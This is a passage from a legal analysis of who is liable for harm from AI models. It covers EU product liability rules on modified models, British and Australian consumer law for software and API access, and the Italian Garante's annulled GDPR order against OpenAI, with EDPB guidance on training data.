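Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer, but is not liable for damage connected with a part they did not change. The directive refers to product safety law for the meaning of "substantial". If that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard.

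Hacker and Holweg argue that judges should use the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification, so that a company treated as a new provider under the AI Act automatically becomes a manufacturer under the directive. The European Commission's AI Office assesses changes to models partly by computing power, with a threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original. Hacker and Holweg would add a second test for changes that need little computing but significantly increase risk. They generally consider it insubstantial to rewrite a model's instructions or connect it to ordinary documents, but substantial to retrain it with human feedback or alter its weights to remove safeguards.

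They then propose allocating liability by testing both the original and modified models. If the original model also produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, its developer is liable. If only the modified model does, the company that modified it is liable. If both companies contributed, both are liable. They give the example of a chatbot that offers suicidal advice because the company retraining it overlooked psychological warning signs. The original developer would not be liable for that, or for an assistant that endangered maintenance workers by relying on outdated manuals supplied by the integrator.

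The comparison is sensible but would sometimes be difficult to make. A dangerous answer may be so rare that both sides could argue for years about statistical significance. The integrator or the claimant also needs access to the original model, which an API developer may have withdrawn from sale by the time of the trial. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary archive of unmodified models, with a presumption against developers that deposit nothing. They acknowledge that the presumption would need new legislation.

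Their examples also assume that the original developer has lost control of the modified model. But developers often keep control when customers fine-tune a model through an API, because the developer's servers do the extra training and run the result. Article 4 treats a change as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises it. On that reading, a developer that offers fine-tuning could remain liable to the victim for defects introduced by its customer's data. To use the component maker's defence, the developer would have to argue that the data amounted to instructions from the customer.

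The same words, taken literally, could make an open-weight developer responsible for every modification, because its licence authorises people to modify the model. Article 8's rule on new manufacturers would then have almost no effect for open-weight models, so courts will probably read "authorises" more narrowly.

### Developers outside the EU

Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and when a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to act for the manufacturer. If neither exists, a fulfilment company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch can be liable. A distributor can be liable if it does not name a responsible company, or its own supplier, within a month of a request.

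The legislators designed these rules with physical goods in mind. An API needs no warehouse, and an integrator that buys access directly from an American developer may have no separate importer to sue. The representative is a more promising defendant, because the AI Act requires many foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint one. Recital 37 refers to representatives that manufacturers appoint for specified tasks under EU legislation, which could include this role. If courts agree, anyone who accepts such an appointment takes on strict liability for the developer's model. The developer also remains liable, but enforcing a European judgment against its assets at home may take a second lawsuit.

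### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the revised product liability rules together with an AI Liability Directive, which it has since withdrawn. The withdrawn directive covered claims that require proof of fault under national law. It would have let judges order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and required courts to presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It would have helped people whose harm the product liability rules do not cover, including victims of discrimination.

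Hacker and Holweg, who report the withdrawal, call it potentially "hasty and ill-conceived" and want the proposal revived. They argue that individuals suing under national law will find it hard, and sometimes impossible, to prove fault when several companies contributed to an AI product. *AI as product vs AI as service*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that when harm results from how a professional implemented or interpreted an AI system, the victim must prove a breach of professional standards. These gaps are real, but the proposal might have helped victims less against developers than against integrators and deployers, because its disclosure rule applied only to high-risk systems and a model alone is not a system.

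National law can still reach a developer without the proposal. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box if it did not act after learning of them. They think the same principle covers language models. It would work against a developer that runs its own chatbot or API, since the developer can block an output after a complaint, but it would do little against someone who has published a model's weights. Hacker and Holweg also argue that breaking the AI Act could itself support a damages claim in countries such as Germany, which allow claims for breaches of laws that protect individuals. A developer would reply that the duties on general-purpose models protect the public as a whole.

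### Why British law leaves software uncertain

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as "any goods or electricity" and includes components of other products. Its definition of goods mentions substances, growing crops, ships, aircraft and vehicles, but not software. In a 1996 case about faulty software for administering the community charge, a local tax, an English appeal judge thought that a disk containing a program was goods but that the program alone was not. His remark was not necessary to the decision, but it has influenced the law since. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice treated downloaded software as goods in a British case about the rights of sales agents. The law on sales agents has different aims from the 1987 Act, so the ruling does not settle whether the Act covers software alone.

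According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepted in its draft statement that the Act applies when a manufacturer builds AI into a tangible product. The Taskforce left "pure software" to the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law of England and Wales. A person injured by a household robot could therefore use the Act against the robot's manufacturer. Using it against the model's developer would be harder, because a component must itself be goods, and a developer that supplies only software could argue that it has supplied none. If the robot sends requests to a model on distant servers, the claimant would also have to argue that the model is part of the robot.

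A person harmed by a purely digital product would usually have to sue in negligence. But A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce, in its final statement, considered a developer unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or "insufficiently tested" uses of its general-purpose model.

Claimants have also struggled even when the Act applies. In 2022 the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim over a metal hip implant because the patient had not proved that it was less safe than the alternatives. A claimant suing over a model might have to show that it made more dangerous errors than comparable products, without the presumptions that the EU now provides.

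### The Law Commission's review

The government raised the possibility of reform in a 2023 consultation on product safety, but no new law followed. In July 2025 the Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) said that a coming review of product liability would consider AI. The review's terms of reference, published that December as the Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025), describe the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the review's remit includes downloadable software and modified software.

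The consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. According to the Law Commission's project page, *Product liability*, the provisional proposals would extend the Act to software and AI systems, including those supplied digitally, and to the design features of social media platforms. Products would count as supplied however they reached the customer, and the law would clarify who is liable after a product is substantially modified. The Commission also proposes a presumption of defect for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, compensation for lost data and a new framework for psychiatric harm. UK authorised representatives and online marketplaces could also become liable.

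These proposals are close to the EU's rules and are similarly unclear about whether they cover a model on its own, since the summary mentions AI systems and software but not AI models. The Commission could remove the doubt by naming models as products or components in its final recommendations. It would also have to decide whether API access counts as supplying a product, which matters more for most developers than how downloads are treated.

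The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and only Parliament can change the Act. Northern Ireland may get new rules much sooner. CMS writes that the EU directive will "seemingly" apply there, because Northern Ireland kept some EU product law after Brexit. If so, a person in Belfast harmed by an app could bring a strict liability claim against the developer of the model it uses, while a person in Liverpool harmed by the same app would probably have to prove negligence.

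## The Australian Consumer Law: when an overseas developer counts as a manufacturer

The Australian Consumer Law lists computer software in its definition of goods, so Australian claimants do not face the British doubt about whether a program can be goods. The law is a schedule to the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010*, which the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) reproduces as it stood on 1 July 2025. The law covers misleading conduct, guarantees of quality and manufacturers' liability for unsafe goods. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces it alongside state and territory regulators, and people who suffer loss can also sue.

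The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found the law broadly adequate for AI, but unclear on the line between goods and services and on who counts as a manufacturer in an AI supply chain. Most claims against a developer depend on those two definitions.

### Goods, services and manufacturers

Goods include vehicles, animals, electricity, computer software and component parts. Services include almost any right, benefit or facility that a business provides, unless it amounts to a supply of goods. Because a supply cannot be both, a court has to classify a mixed transaction as a whole. For example, the Treasury expects that a security system with online footage storage would most likely be goods.

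API access looks like a service, because the integrator uses a program on somebody else's computers and never receives a copy.

A manufacturer is anyone who produces, processes or assembles goods. The term also covers a company that presents itself to the public as the maker, puts its brand on goods it supplies, or lets another business present it as the maker. If the real maker has no place of business in Australia, both the maker and the importer count as manufacturers. In Leeks v FXC (2002), which the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley discusses, a buyer could sue both the American maker and the Australian importer.

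These extensions help less against developers than their breadth suggests. The brand rule applies only to goods that the brand's owner supplies, so a developer's logo on an integrator's toy would not be enough unless the developer had let the integrator present the developer as the toy's maker. The importer rule does not cover an integrator that buys API access from a Californian company, because it brings no goods into Australia. An integrator that downloads open weights might be importing goods, but the statute does not specify whether a download counts.

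### Valve and the overseas supplier

The leading case on software and foreign sellers is the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Valve Corporation (No 3)* (2016). The ACCC sued Valve, the American company that runs the online games platform Steam, over what its customer agreements and refund policies told Australians about their rights. Valve argued that it supplied a service, that the Australian consumer guarantees did not cover contracts governed by foreign law, and that it neither acted nor did business in Australia. Justice Edelman rejected all of these arguments.

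The judge took software to mean instructions or programs that make hardware work, and treated the music and images in a game as data, according to an article on Mondaq. But Steam's users had to download and install programs before they could play, and he held that software was central to what Valve supplied. Valve did not contest this point on appeal, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *Valve appeal dismissed*, so it rests on one judge's ruling.

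The distinction between software and data matters for open-weight models because a developer could argue that a file of weights is only data. A release that includes code for running the model looks more like one of Valve's games.

King & Wood Mallesons' *Not playing games* explains that the ACCC also had to show either that Valve's conduct took place in Australia or that Valve carried on business there. Valve's staff and premises were abroad, and it processed payments in Washington State. But it owned servers in Australia, paid local service providers and had over 2.2 million Australian accounts, according to Conventus Law (2016). The judge found that Valve met both tests. He also held that the guarantees applied even though foreign law governed Valve's contracts. The Federal Court of Australia dismissed Valve's appeal in *Valve Corporation v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*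 (2017), and Valve had to pay a penalty of A$3 million.

The Valve case is only a partial guide to model developers because Valve sold directly to the public. Its customers held accounts with it, installed its software and agreed to its terms. A developer that sells only API access has no direct link with the people who use an integrator's app. If the integrator is also foreign, the developer may have no dealings with Australia. A developer whose own chatbot has many Australian subscribers would find it harder to deny that it carries on business in Australia, and the law would then probably cover its API sales too.

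Claimants can now sue foreign companies more easily. The Treasury notes that they no longer need the Federal Court's permission to serve a claim abroad, and that Parliament confirmed in 2022 that the ACCC can serve certain notices outside Australia. Neither change helps a claimant collect money from a company with no Australian assets.

### Misleading conduct

Section 18 forbids misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. It applies whether the developer supplies goods or services, and the victim does not have to be a consumer. An integrator can therefore sue a developer that exaggerated its model's reliability, whereas in the United States only the FTC can enforce Section 5. A developer can be liable even if it honestly believed its claim. A promise about the future, such as a claim that the next version will not invent sources, also counts as misleading if the developer had no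 reasonable grounds for it.

The developer is harder to hold responsible for what an integrator's chatbot tells the public. The Treasury gives the example of a small business that pays for an off-the-shelf customer-service chatbot. The business is liable if the chatbot misleads its customers, and the Treasury does not suggest that those customers could also sue the supplier.

A claimant would have to show that the supplier itself engaged in misleading conduct. In Google v ACCC (2013), the High Court held that Google had not done so merely by displaying advertisers' misleading links, because it had not adopted or endorsed them. The claimant could reply that a model composes its answers, while Google only displayed other people's words. The ACCC won penalties in 2022 against Trivago, a hotel-comparison site whose algorithm produced misleading results, but Trivago showed those results to consumers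 on its own site.

A claimant could also argue that the developer was involved in the integrator's breach. The statute covers anyone who aids a breach or is knowingly concerned in one, and the High Court held in Yorke v Lucas (1985) that such a person must know the essential facts. The FTC's current test is wider because it includes suppliers that had reason to know.

Some submissions to the review objected that a rule without a fault requirement is hard on businesses whose AI generates false information. The Treasury refused to reconsider the rule, arguing that businesses must make sure the technology they use is fit for purpose.

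### Consumer guarantees

The law adds guarantees to consumer purchases, and a contract cannot exclude them. Goods must be as safe, durable and free from defects as a reasonable consumer would find acceptable. Suppliers must provide services with due care and skill, and the services must be fit for any purpose the customer has made known.

Someone who buys an integrator's app has these rights against its seller. They have no claim against the developer as a supplier, because it supplied them with nothing. But the integrator may itself be a consumer, because the law generally protects business purchases of up to A$100,000. In the Treasury's chatbot example, which relies on this rule, a small business could seek a remedy from its supplier if a malfunction made the service unfit for its purpose.

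A business that buys goods to resell them or build them into something else is not a consumer, but the statute has no such exclusion for services. An integrator that spends less than the limit on API access can therefore claim against the developer if that access is a service, but not if it is goods. Classifying access as a service helps the integrator, even though it weakens an injured user's case.

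The integrator may still recover little. To show that the service was unfit for its purpose, the integrator must have reasonably relied on the developer's skill or judgement, which is harder to show if the developer tells customers in its documentation to test the model themselves. Section 64A also lets suppliers of services not ordinarily bought for personal use limit their liability to providing the service again or paying for a replacement. The limit fails if the integrator shows that relying on it would be unfair or unreasonable. The Treasury's example omits this limit, although running the chatbot again would do little to remedy the harm its first answer caused.

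### The manufacturer's duty to compensate

Manufacturers of goods have two further obligations. According to the law firm HWL Ebsworth, a consumer whose goods fail certain guarantees, such as the one on quality, has three years from when they knew or should have known of the failure to claim damages directly from the manufacturer. A manufacturer at fault must also reimburse the seller for fixing the problem. It cannot contract out of that duty, though it can limit its liability for some commercial goods.

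Both obligations depend on a supply of goods, so neither applies to a developer that sells only API access. If a shop refunds a customer for a talking toy that gave dangerous advice, the shop can recover the cost from the toy's maker. But to recover that cost from the developer, the maker would have to rely on their contract or on the guarantees for services.

The government was already considering penalties for manufacturers that fail to reimburse sellers. The Treasury expects such reforms to produce more court decisions on this part of the law, which courts have seldom considered.

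### Safety defects

Part 3-5 of the law makes a manufacturer liable, without proof of fault, when a safety defect in its goods injures someone. Goods have a safety defect if they are less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. The injured person can claim even if they did not buy the goods. Relatives can claim for their own losses, and owners can claim for damage to household goods and private buildings.

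A developer whose model runs inside a device could be liable as a component maker. It would have the defences that every manufacturer has, plus a component maker's defence if the defect was due solely to the finished product's design, markings, instructions or warnings. An API developer would argue that it sold the device's maker a service, even if the device is goods to its buyer. The claimant could reply that a device that cannot work without the model contains it as a component. But the Australian definition has no equivalent of the EU directive's "related service", so the developer has the better argument.

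Even a developer's own chatbot may fall outside Part 3-5. The Treasury's glossary gives an online customer-service chatbot as an example of an AI-enabled service. When submissions raised chatbots that encourage self-harm, the Treasury discussed which psychological injuries the law covers, but not whether a chatbot is goods. If it is a service, a family in Megan Garcia's position could not use Part 3-5. If the chatbot came as a downloaded app, the family could rely on Valve to argue that the app is goods, but the developer would argue that the app only gives access to a service.

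Submissions also disagreed about psychological injury. The Act's definition of personal injury leaves out mental impairment that is not a recognised psychiatric illness, and some submissions wanted wider protection. The Treasury replied that courts have interpreted the compensation provisions broadly and might go further in a suitable case. No court had yet applied Part 3-5 to psychological harm.

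A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it supplied the goods. The Treasury accepted that this defence suits software poorly, because a manufacturer can change a smart fridge's safety with an update after the sale. It suggested a technical amendment to account for the manufacturer's continuing control, as the EU directive does.

The Treasury saw no need to change the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Some submitters feared that developers would use it whenever a model produced an unpredictable answer. The Treasury thought the defence would probably fail if a flaw in a language model became known after release and the maker could have fixed it before it caused harm. That reading is generous to claimants, because section 142, in the text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), refers to the state of knowledge when the manufacturer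 supplied the goods. A claimant would do better to argue that each update is a new supply.

Developers that give their weights away could also argue that they have not supplied them. For Part 3-5 and the consumer guarantees, a donation is not a supply unless it is promotional. Like the EU's open-source exemption, this rule would probably protect a university better than a company that releases weights to attract customers.

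The law also lets people who do not know who made a product ask its suppliers to identify the manufacturer. A supplier that does not comply within 30 days can be treated as the manufacturer. Such a request would identify an app's maker but not necessarily the developer of its model, which was the problem the Tennessee teenagers faced.

### The Treasury's proposals and the government's response

The Treasury suggested adding digital products, or a similar class of software, to the list of goods and naming their makers in the definition of manufacturer. It also wanted clearer guidance from the ACCC. It rejected some submissions' proposal for a separate legal category for digital products, like the one British consumer law has for "digital content". It argued that a new category would be a major change and could make mixed purchases even harder to classify.

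Others wanted less change, including AFIA, the finance industry association, whose *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* opposed AI-specific amendments. Submissions were also divided on whether to copy the presumption of causation in the EU's now-withdrawn AI Liability Directive. The Treasury found too little evidence to support such a presumption and defended the principle that claimants must prove causation.

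The Treasury compared the AI supply chain to that of a caravan, which one business may assemble from many companies' parts. But a caravan's parts are all plainly goods. The main difficulty with AI is that access to a model on the developer's servers may not count as a good, and the proposed amendments would solve this only if "digital products" included such access. Injured users could then bring safety claims against developers that supply models through an API, but integrators would lose their guarantees unless Parliament also changed the resale exclusion.

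The Treasury also concluded that Australian consumers have similar protection to EU consumers, and sometimes better. This conclusion is hard to accept for safety claims, because the new EU rules add disclosure of evidence and presumptions of defect that Australia lacks.

The Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), the government's ministerial statement of 3 October, described the proposals as "a handful of minor changes". It promised to consult the states and territories and to make the changes "when appropriate". There appears to be no 2026 legislation amending the two definitions, although the government reconsidered its wider reliance on existing laws after an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal.

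## Italy's order against OpenAI: data protection and the question of which regulator may act

Data protection law can apply to a developer whether its model is a good, a service or neither, because it regulates what the developer does with information about people. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine and the rest of the order, holding that by November 2024 only the Irish regulator could decide the case. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

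The law in question is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. A controller needs one of six legal bases to use personal data, such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest" that people's own rights do not override. It must also tell people what it does with their data and be able to show that it complies. For the most serious breaches, a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

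### The Garante's case against OpenAI

The case began with a software fault on 20 March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order restricting OpenAI's use of data about people in Italy. It suspended that order on 11 April, subject to nine conditions. OpenAI then published a fuller privacy notice, added a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and began asking users their age. The final order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), dealt mainly with OpenAI's conduct before those changes.

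The most important finding for other developers concerned training data. OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources, and that it could not exclude all personal information because the model needed such information to learn how language works. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis. The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal basis before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, since its earliest written assessment was a draft from February 2023. The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest could justify the training, and sent that question to Ireland's regulator. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes this as a finding that the training had no adequate legal basis. That goes too far, because a company may have a valid basis that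 it failed to document.

OpenAI also argued that the GDPR did not apply until Europeans had discovered ChatGPT and begun using it as a service. The Garante replied that OpenAI had offered the service to Europeans from the day it put a free website online, and applied the GDPR from that date. A developer that trained its model abroad and sold only API access to businesses could make a stronger version of OpenAI's argument.

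The Garante's complaint about transparency was partly that OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English and explained only how the company used its users' data, although OpenAI had potentially collected information about the whole Italian population. Users learned that OpenAI might use their data to improve its services, but the Garante thought few would understand this to mean training a language model. OpenAI pointed to more than 170 papers, articles and posts it had published since 2016, but the Garante answered that ordinary people had no reason to read them.

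OpenAI's terms let 13- to 17-year-olds use ChatGPT with a parent's permission, but the company checked neither their age nor the permission. It argued that the law did not require age checks. The Garante relied instead on the GDPR's general duty to build suitable safeguards into a service. Megan Garcia claimed that the lack of age checks in Character.AI was a design defect, so the same missing feature can lead to both a data protection claim and a product liability claim when the developer runs the app.

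OpenAI had reported the March 2023 breach to the Irish regulator within the 72-hour limit and expected it to pass the report on. It had not told the Garante, although the breach had potentially affected 440 people in Italy. OpenAI did not yet have an Irish subsidiary and set one up the next day.

The last finding concerned one of the nine conditions, which required OpenAI to run a publicity campaign about training and agree its content with the Garante. OpenAI arranged a newspaper interview and bought advertisements in two newspapers without that agreement. The Garante fined OpenAI €5.68 million for this, €320,000 for the unreported breach, and €9 million for the failings on legal basis, transparency and age checks together. The total was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, and more than a third of it was for disobeying the regulator. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run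 a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online, to tell people how it used their data and how they could object.

### How the case became Ireland's

The one-stop-shop spares a company from dealing separately with every regulator in the EU. The regulator in the country of its main or only EU establishment leads on cross-border cases and cooperates with the others. A company with no EU establishment has no lead regulator, so each national regulator can act on its own territory.

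OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as one on 15 February 2024. The Garante had opened formal proceedings three weeks earlier, and it made its final decision that November.

The Garante tried to divide the case. It kept the breaches it considered finished before 15 February 2024 and sent Ireland those it thought were continuing, including the complaint that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. The division was hard to apply consistently. The Garante treated the missing legal basis, the poor privacy information and the absence of age checks as breaches completed on launch day, but when assessing their seriousness, it counted them as lasting until 30 March 2023.

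### The Court of Rome's reasoning

OpenAI challenged the order on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. In the final judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), Judge Damiana Colla accepted the first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case.

The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company sets up its first EU establishment while a case is pending. Colla relied on Opinion 8/2019 of the European Data Protection Board (the Board), which brings together the national regulators. Under that opinion, the original regulator must transfer any pending case to the new lead regulator. The opinion is not legislation, but she treated it as authoritative guidance. She held that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but should have transferred it as soon as the DPC recognised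 the Irish establishment.

The Garante argued that the transfer rule covered only continuing breaches, because the Board had written that the questions before it "mainly" concerned such breaches. Colla drew the opposite conclusion, since questions that mainly concerned continuing breaches could sometimes concern finished ones too. In her view, the date of a regulator's final decision determines its power to act, because that date is easy to identify. If the power depended on the type of breach, a court would have to examine the merits of a case to find out which regulator should have decided it. Several regulators could also end up with parts of the same case, as had happened here.

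The Garante also argued that the rules in force at the time of the breach should govern the case. Colla replied that only the facts had changed since then. She also concluded that none of the exceptions to the one-stop-shop applied. These let a national regulator act in purely local cases, take urgent temporary measures, or handle a case that the lead regulator declines. She added that other regulators investigating OpenAI had sent their files to Ireland.

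Colla decided the case on this point and did not consider the other nine grounds, including whether the GDPR applied from launch day, whether OpenAI had to check ages and whether the fine was too high. WSGR, a law firm that represented OpenAI, announced that the company had prevailed. OpenAI did defeat the order, but the allegations behind it remain undecided.

### The criticism and the opposing view

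The main critics are Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, and Giulio Monga, an Italian data protection lawyer. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), they argue that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it over. A lead regulator's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT. They fear that no regulator may now be able to punish conduct from that period.

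They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that about a dozen European regulators are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek set one up and had it recognised a month before one of those regulators issued a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would cover all the pending cases. The country of establishment might then be unable to punish breaches that had already ended elsewhere. PPC Land says other foreign companies could repeat this sequence.

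The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) takes the opposite view, though not in reply. It argues that the judgment gives companies a clear rule based on dates, and that the case "merely changes hands". The allegations would presumably pass to the DPC, which would work with the other regulators.

The wording of Opinion 8/2019 supports the law firm, because it provides that the new lead regulator will continue the transferred case. But an opinion cannot give a regulator a power it lacks under the GDPR, and Colla did not explain where Ireland's power over breaches that had already ended would come from. This is the critics' best point. Their claim that Ireland had no connection with the launch is weaker, because OpenAI chose to report the March 2023 breach there and the DPC could already act for people on its own territory.

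ADVANT Nctm also relies on two decisions Colla had cited from the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. They let the Garante act against companies with operations in Italy, but they give little support here. Colla accepted that the Garante lawfully opened this case in January 2024, which would have been impossible if it could act only against companies established in Italy.

The strategy that the critics fear is also limited because a company needs a real establishment, not just a registered office. *L'Europa val bene una birra* (2026), a set of conference slides, summarises a later Board opinion that a subsidiary is not a company's main EU establishment if people elsewhere make the decisions about personal data. The company must prove that it qualifies. Colla did not examine who made those decisions at OpenAI, and treated the Irish subsidiary as the company's single establishment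 because the DPC had recognised it.

Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice should settle the question. An appeal to the Court of Cassation could lead to such a ruling, since a national court of last resort must ordinarily refer an unsettled point of EU law. No appeal was publicly known by early December 2026. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, ends with the annulment.

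### What Ireland has done

No Irish inquiry into ChatGPT's launch, or decision about it, had become public by then either. The DPC has acted on AI training in other cases. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025, after improving its notices and the way people could object. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

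In both cases the regulator acted while the developer could still change its data or its plans. The Garante's emergency order had a similar effect, since OpenAI changed its notices and added an opt-out within weeks. These temporary measures achieved more than the fine, though they set no precedent on whether training is lawful.

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews the DPC's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, including the legal basis for using personal data and the right to object. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) adds that the DPC has recently been discussing AI agents and related model training with several global technology companies.

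### When a model is anonymous

The DPC's dealings with Meta also led it to ask the Board for guidance on training. The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024, about six weeks after the Garante's decision. The opinion addresses the questions that the Rome court left undecided. It does not bind courts, but regulators are expected to follow it.

The first question is whether a trained model still contains personal data. If it does not, the GDPR applies to the model's training but not to the model itself. OpenAI had told the Garante that its model is a set of numbers used to predict the next word, not a database, and that personal data lose their form when the company converts text for training.

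The Board did not accept that this settles the matter. It wrote that regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model trained on personal data qualifies only if the risk is insignificant both that somebody could extract training data about people from the model itself and that users could obtain such data through their questions, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

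The developer has to support a claim of anonymity with evidence, such as records of how it chose and filtered the data and tests of whether attackers could recover that data. This standard is hard to meet for large language models. In 2023 a team including Google DeepMind researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce real people's contact details by asking it to repeat a single word endlessly. Developers who release a model's weights have even more difficulty meeting the standard, because they cannot block suspicious requests or filter the answers.

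### When legitimate interest can justify training

The Board accepted that legitimate interest can justify training if the developer passes a three-step test. The developer must first identify an interest that is lawful, specific and real, such as building a conversational assistant, which was the Board's example. Second, using the personal data must be necessary for that interest. If the developer could achieve the same purpose with less personal data, or none, it cannot rely on legitimate interest for the data it did not need.

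The third step weighs the developer's interest against the rights and interests of the people whose data it uses, taking into account what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who posts on a public forum may not expect a company to train a model on the post. Publishing a privacy notice does not by itself create that expectation. A developer can improve its position by excluding sensitive websites, respecting site owners' requests not to collect their pages, removing identifying details or letting people opt out before training begins.

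OpenAI told the Garante that it excluded sites holding large amounts of personal data and did not collect from the dark web. But it offered non-users no opt-out until the Garante intervened, which would count against it. A late opt-out is also less effective, because a deletion request does not necessarily remove information from the existing model. OpenAI explained that when someone asks for deletion, it stops ChatGPT from giving out the information and keeps it out of future training.

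The Board did not cover special categories of data, such as health, religion and political opinions, which need a further justification under the GDPR. The Garante thought OpenAI had probably collected some of this data. A developer could therefore pass the three-step test and still have trained its model unlawfully.

### Three scenarios after unlawful training

The Board then considered what happens when a developer has trained a model unlawfully and somebody later uses it. It described three scenarios.

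In the first case, the model retains personal data and the company that trained it also uses it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The regulator must decide whether training and use serve separate purposes and how far the original breach affects the later use. If the company relies on legitimate interest for that use too, the original breach counts against it in the balancing step.

In the second case, the model retains personal data and a different company, such as an integrator or deployer, uses that data as a controller. The company is responsible for its own use of the data and should check appropriately that the developer did not train the model unlawfully, with a more thorough check where the risks are greater. The Board would expect it to look at where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach.

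The Garante's order would have been that sort of warning to companies using OpenAI's models, even though it concerned paperwork more than the training itself. Since the annulment, there is no such finding for them to discover. Integrators also have little other evidence, because developers publish only limited information about their training data.

In the third case, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to the model, and the earlier breach does not affect its later use, though the developer remains liable for the original training. If a deployer uses the model to process new personal data, such as customers' questions, the GDPR applies to that processing as usual.

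A regulator can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data or order it to retrain the model. The Board added that, where proportionate, a regulator could order deletion of the training data or even the model. Deletion of the model would be a serious threat to an API developer, because all its customers would lose access. It would have less effect on a model with open weights, since other companies would keep their copies, though they would have to justify their own use under the second scenario.

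### The EU's proposed changes

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would state expressly that developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, while keeping the balancing test and giving people an unconditional right to object. It would also let developers retain small amounts of special-category data that remain in a dataset or model despite efforts to remove them, and would narrow the definition of personal data.

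In June 2026 PPC Land still described these as proposals, and no adopted change to the GDPR's rules on training was known by early December. The provision on legitimate interest would mostly confirm what the Board had already accepted. The proposed change on special-category data would matter more, because it would remove a difficulty that the three-step test does not solve.

### Direct responsibility for training, but not for most later harm

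Product liability law usually reaches a developer only after an integrator's product injures someone. Data protection law can apply as soon as the developer collects personal data for training. The developer is ordinarily the controller at that stage and cannot blame an integrator. A regulator does not need to show that the model is a product, that it is defective or that anyone was injured. Open-weight developers have the same duties during training as those that sell API access.

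But the breach concerns how the developer used the data, and most harm from AI products has nothing to do with that. People can claim compensation under the GDPR only for damage that the breach caused. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, the unlawful collection of somebody else's forum posts did not cause the patient's injury. The company running the chatbot is usually the controller of the data in the patient's own questions. A rejected job applicant likewise has a claim mainly against the employer that made the decision.

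The clearest exception is false information about real people, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator about this in April 2024, and the Polish regulator opened an investigation after a security researcher complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his life. The Garante sent its own accuracy complaint to Ireland, so this part of the Italian case can in principle still be decided despite the dispute over jurisdiction, though no decision has followed.

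Sexual deepfakes also involve personal data, but regulators may find it easier to act against the person who uploads the photograph than against the developer. After complaints about deepfakes, the Italian regulator warned users of tools such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff (Garante Privacy, 2026). The warning may deter some users, but it does not require developers to change their models.

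## Clearview AI: British and Australian privacy law against an overseas supplier

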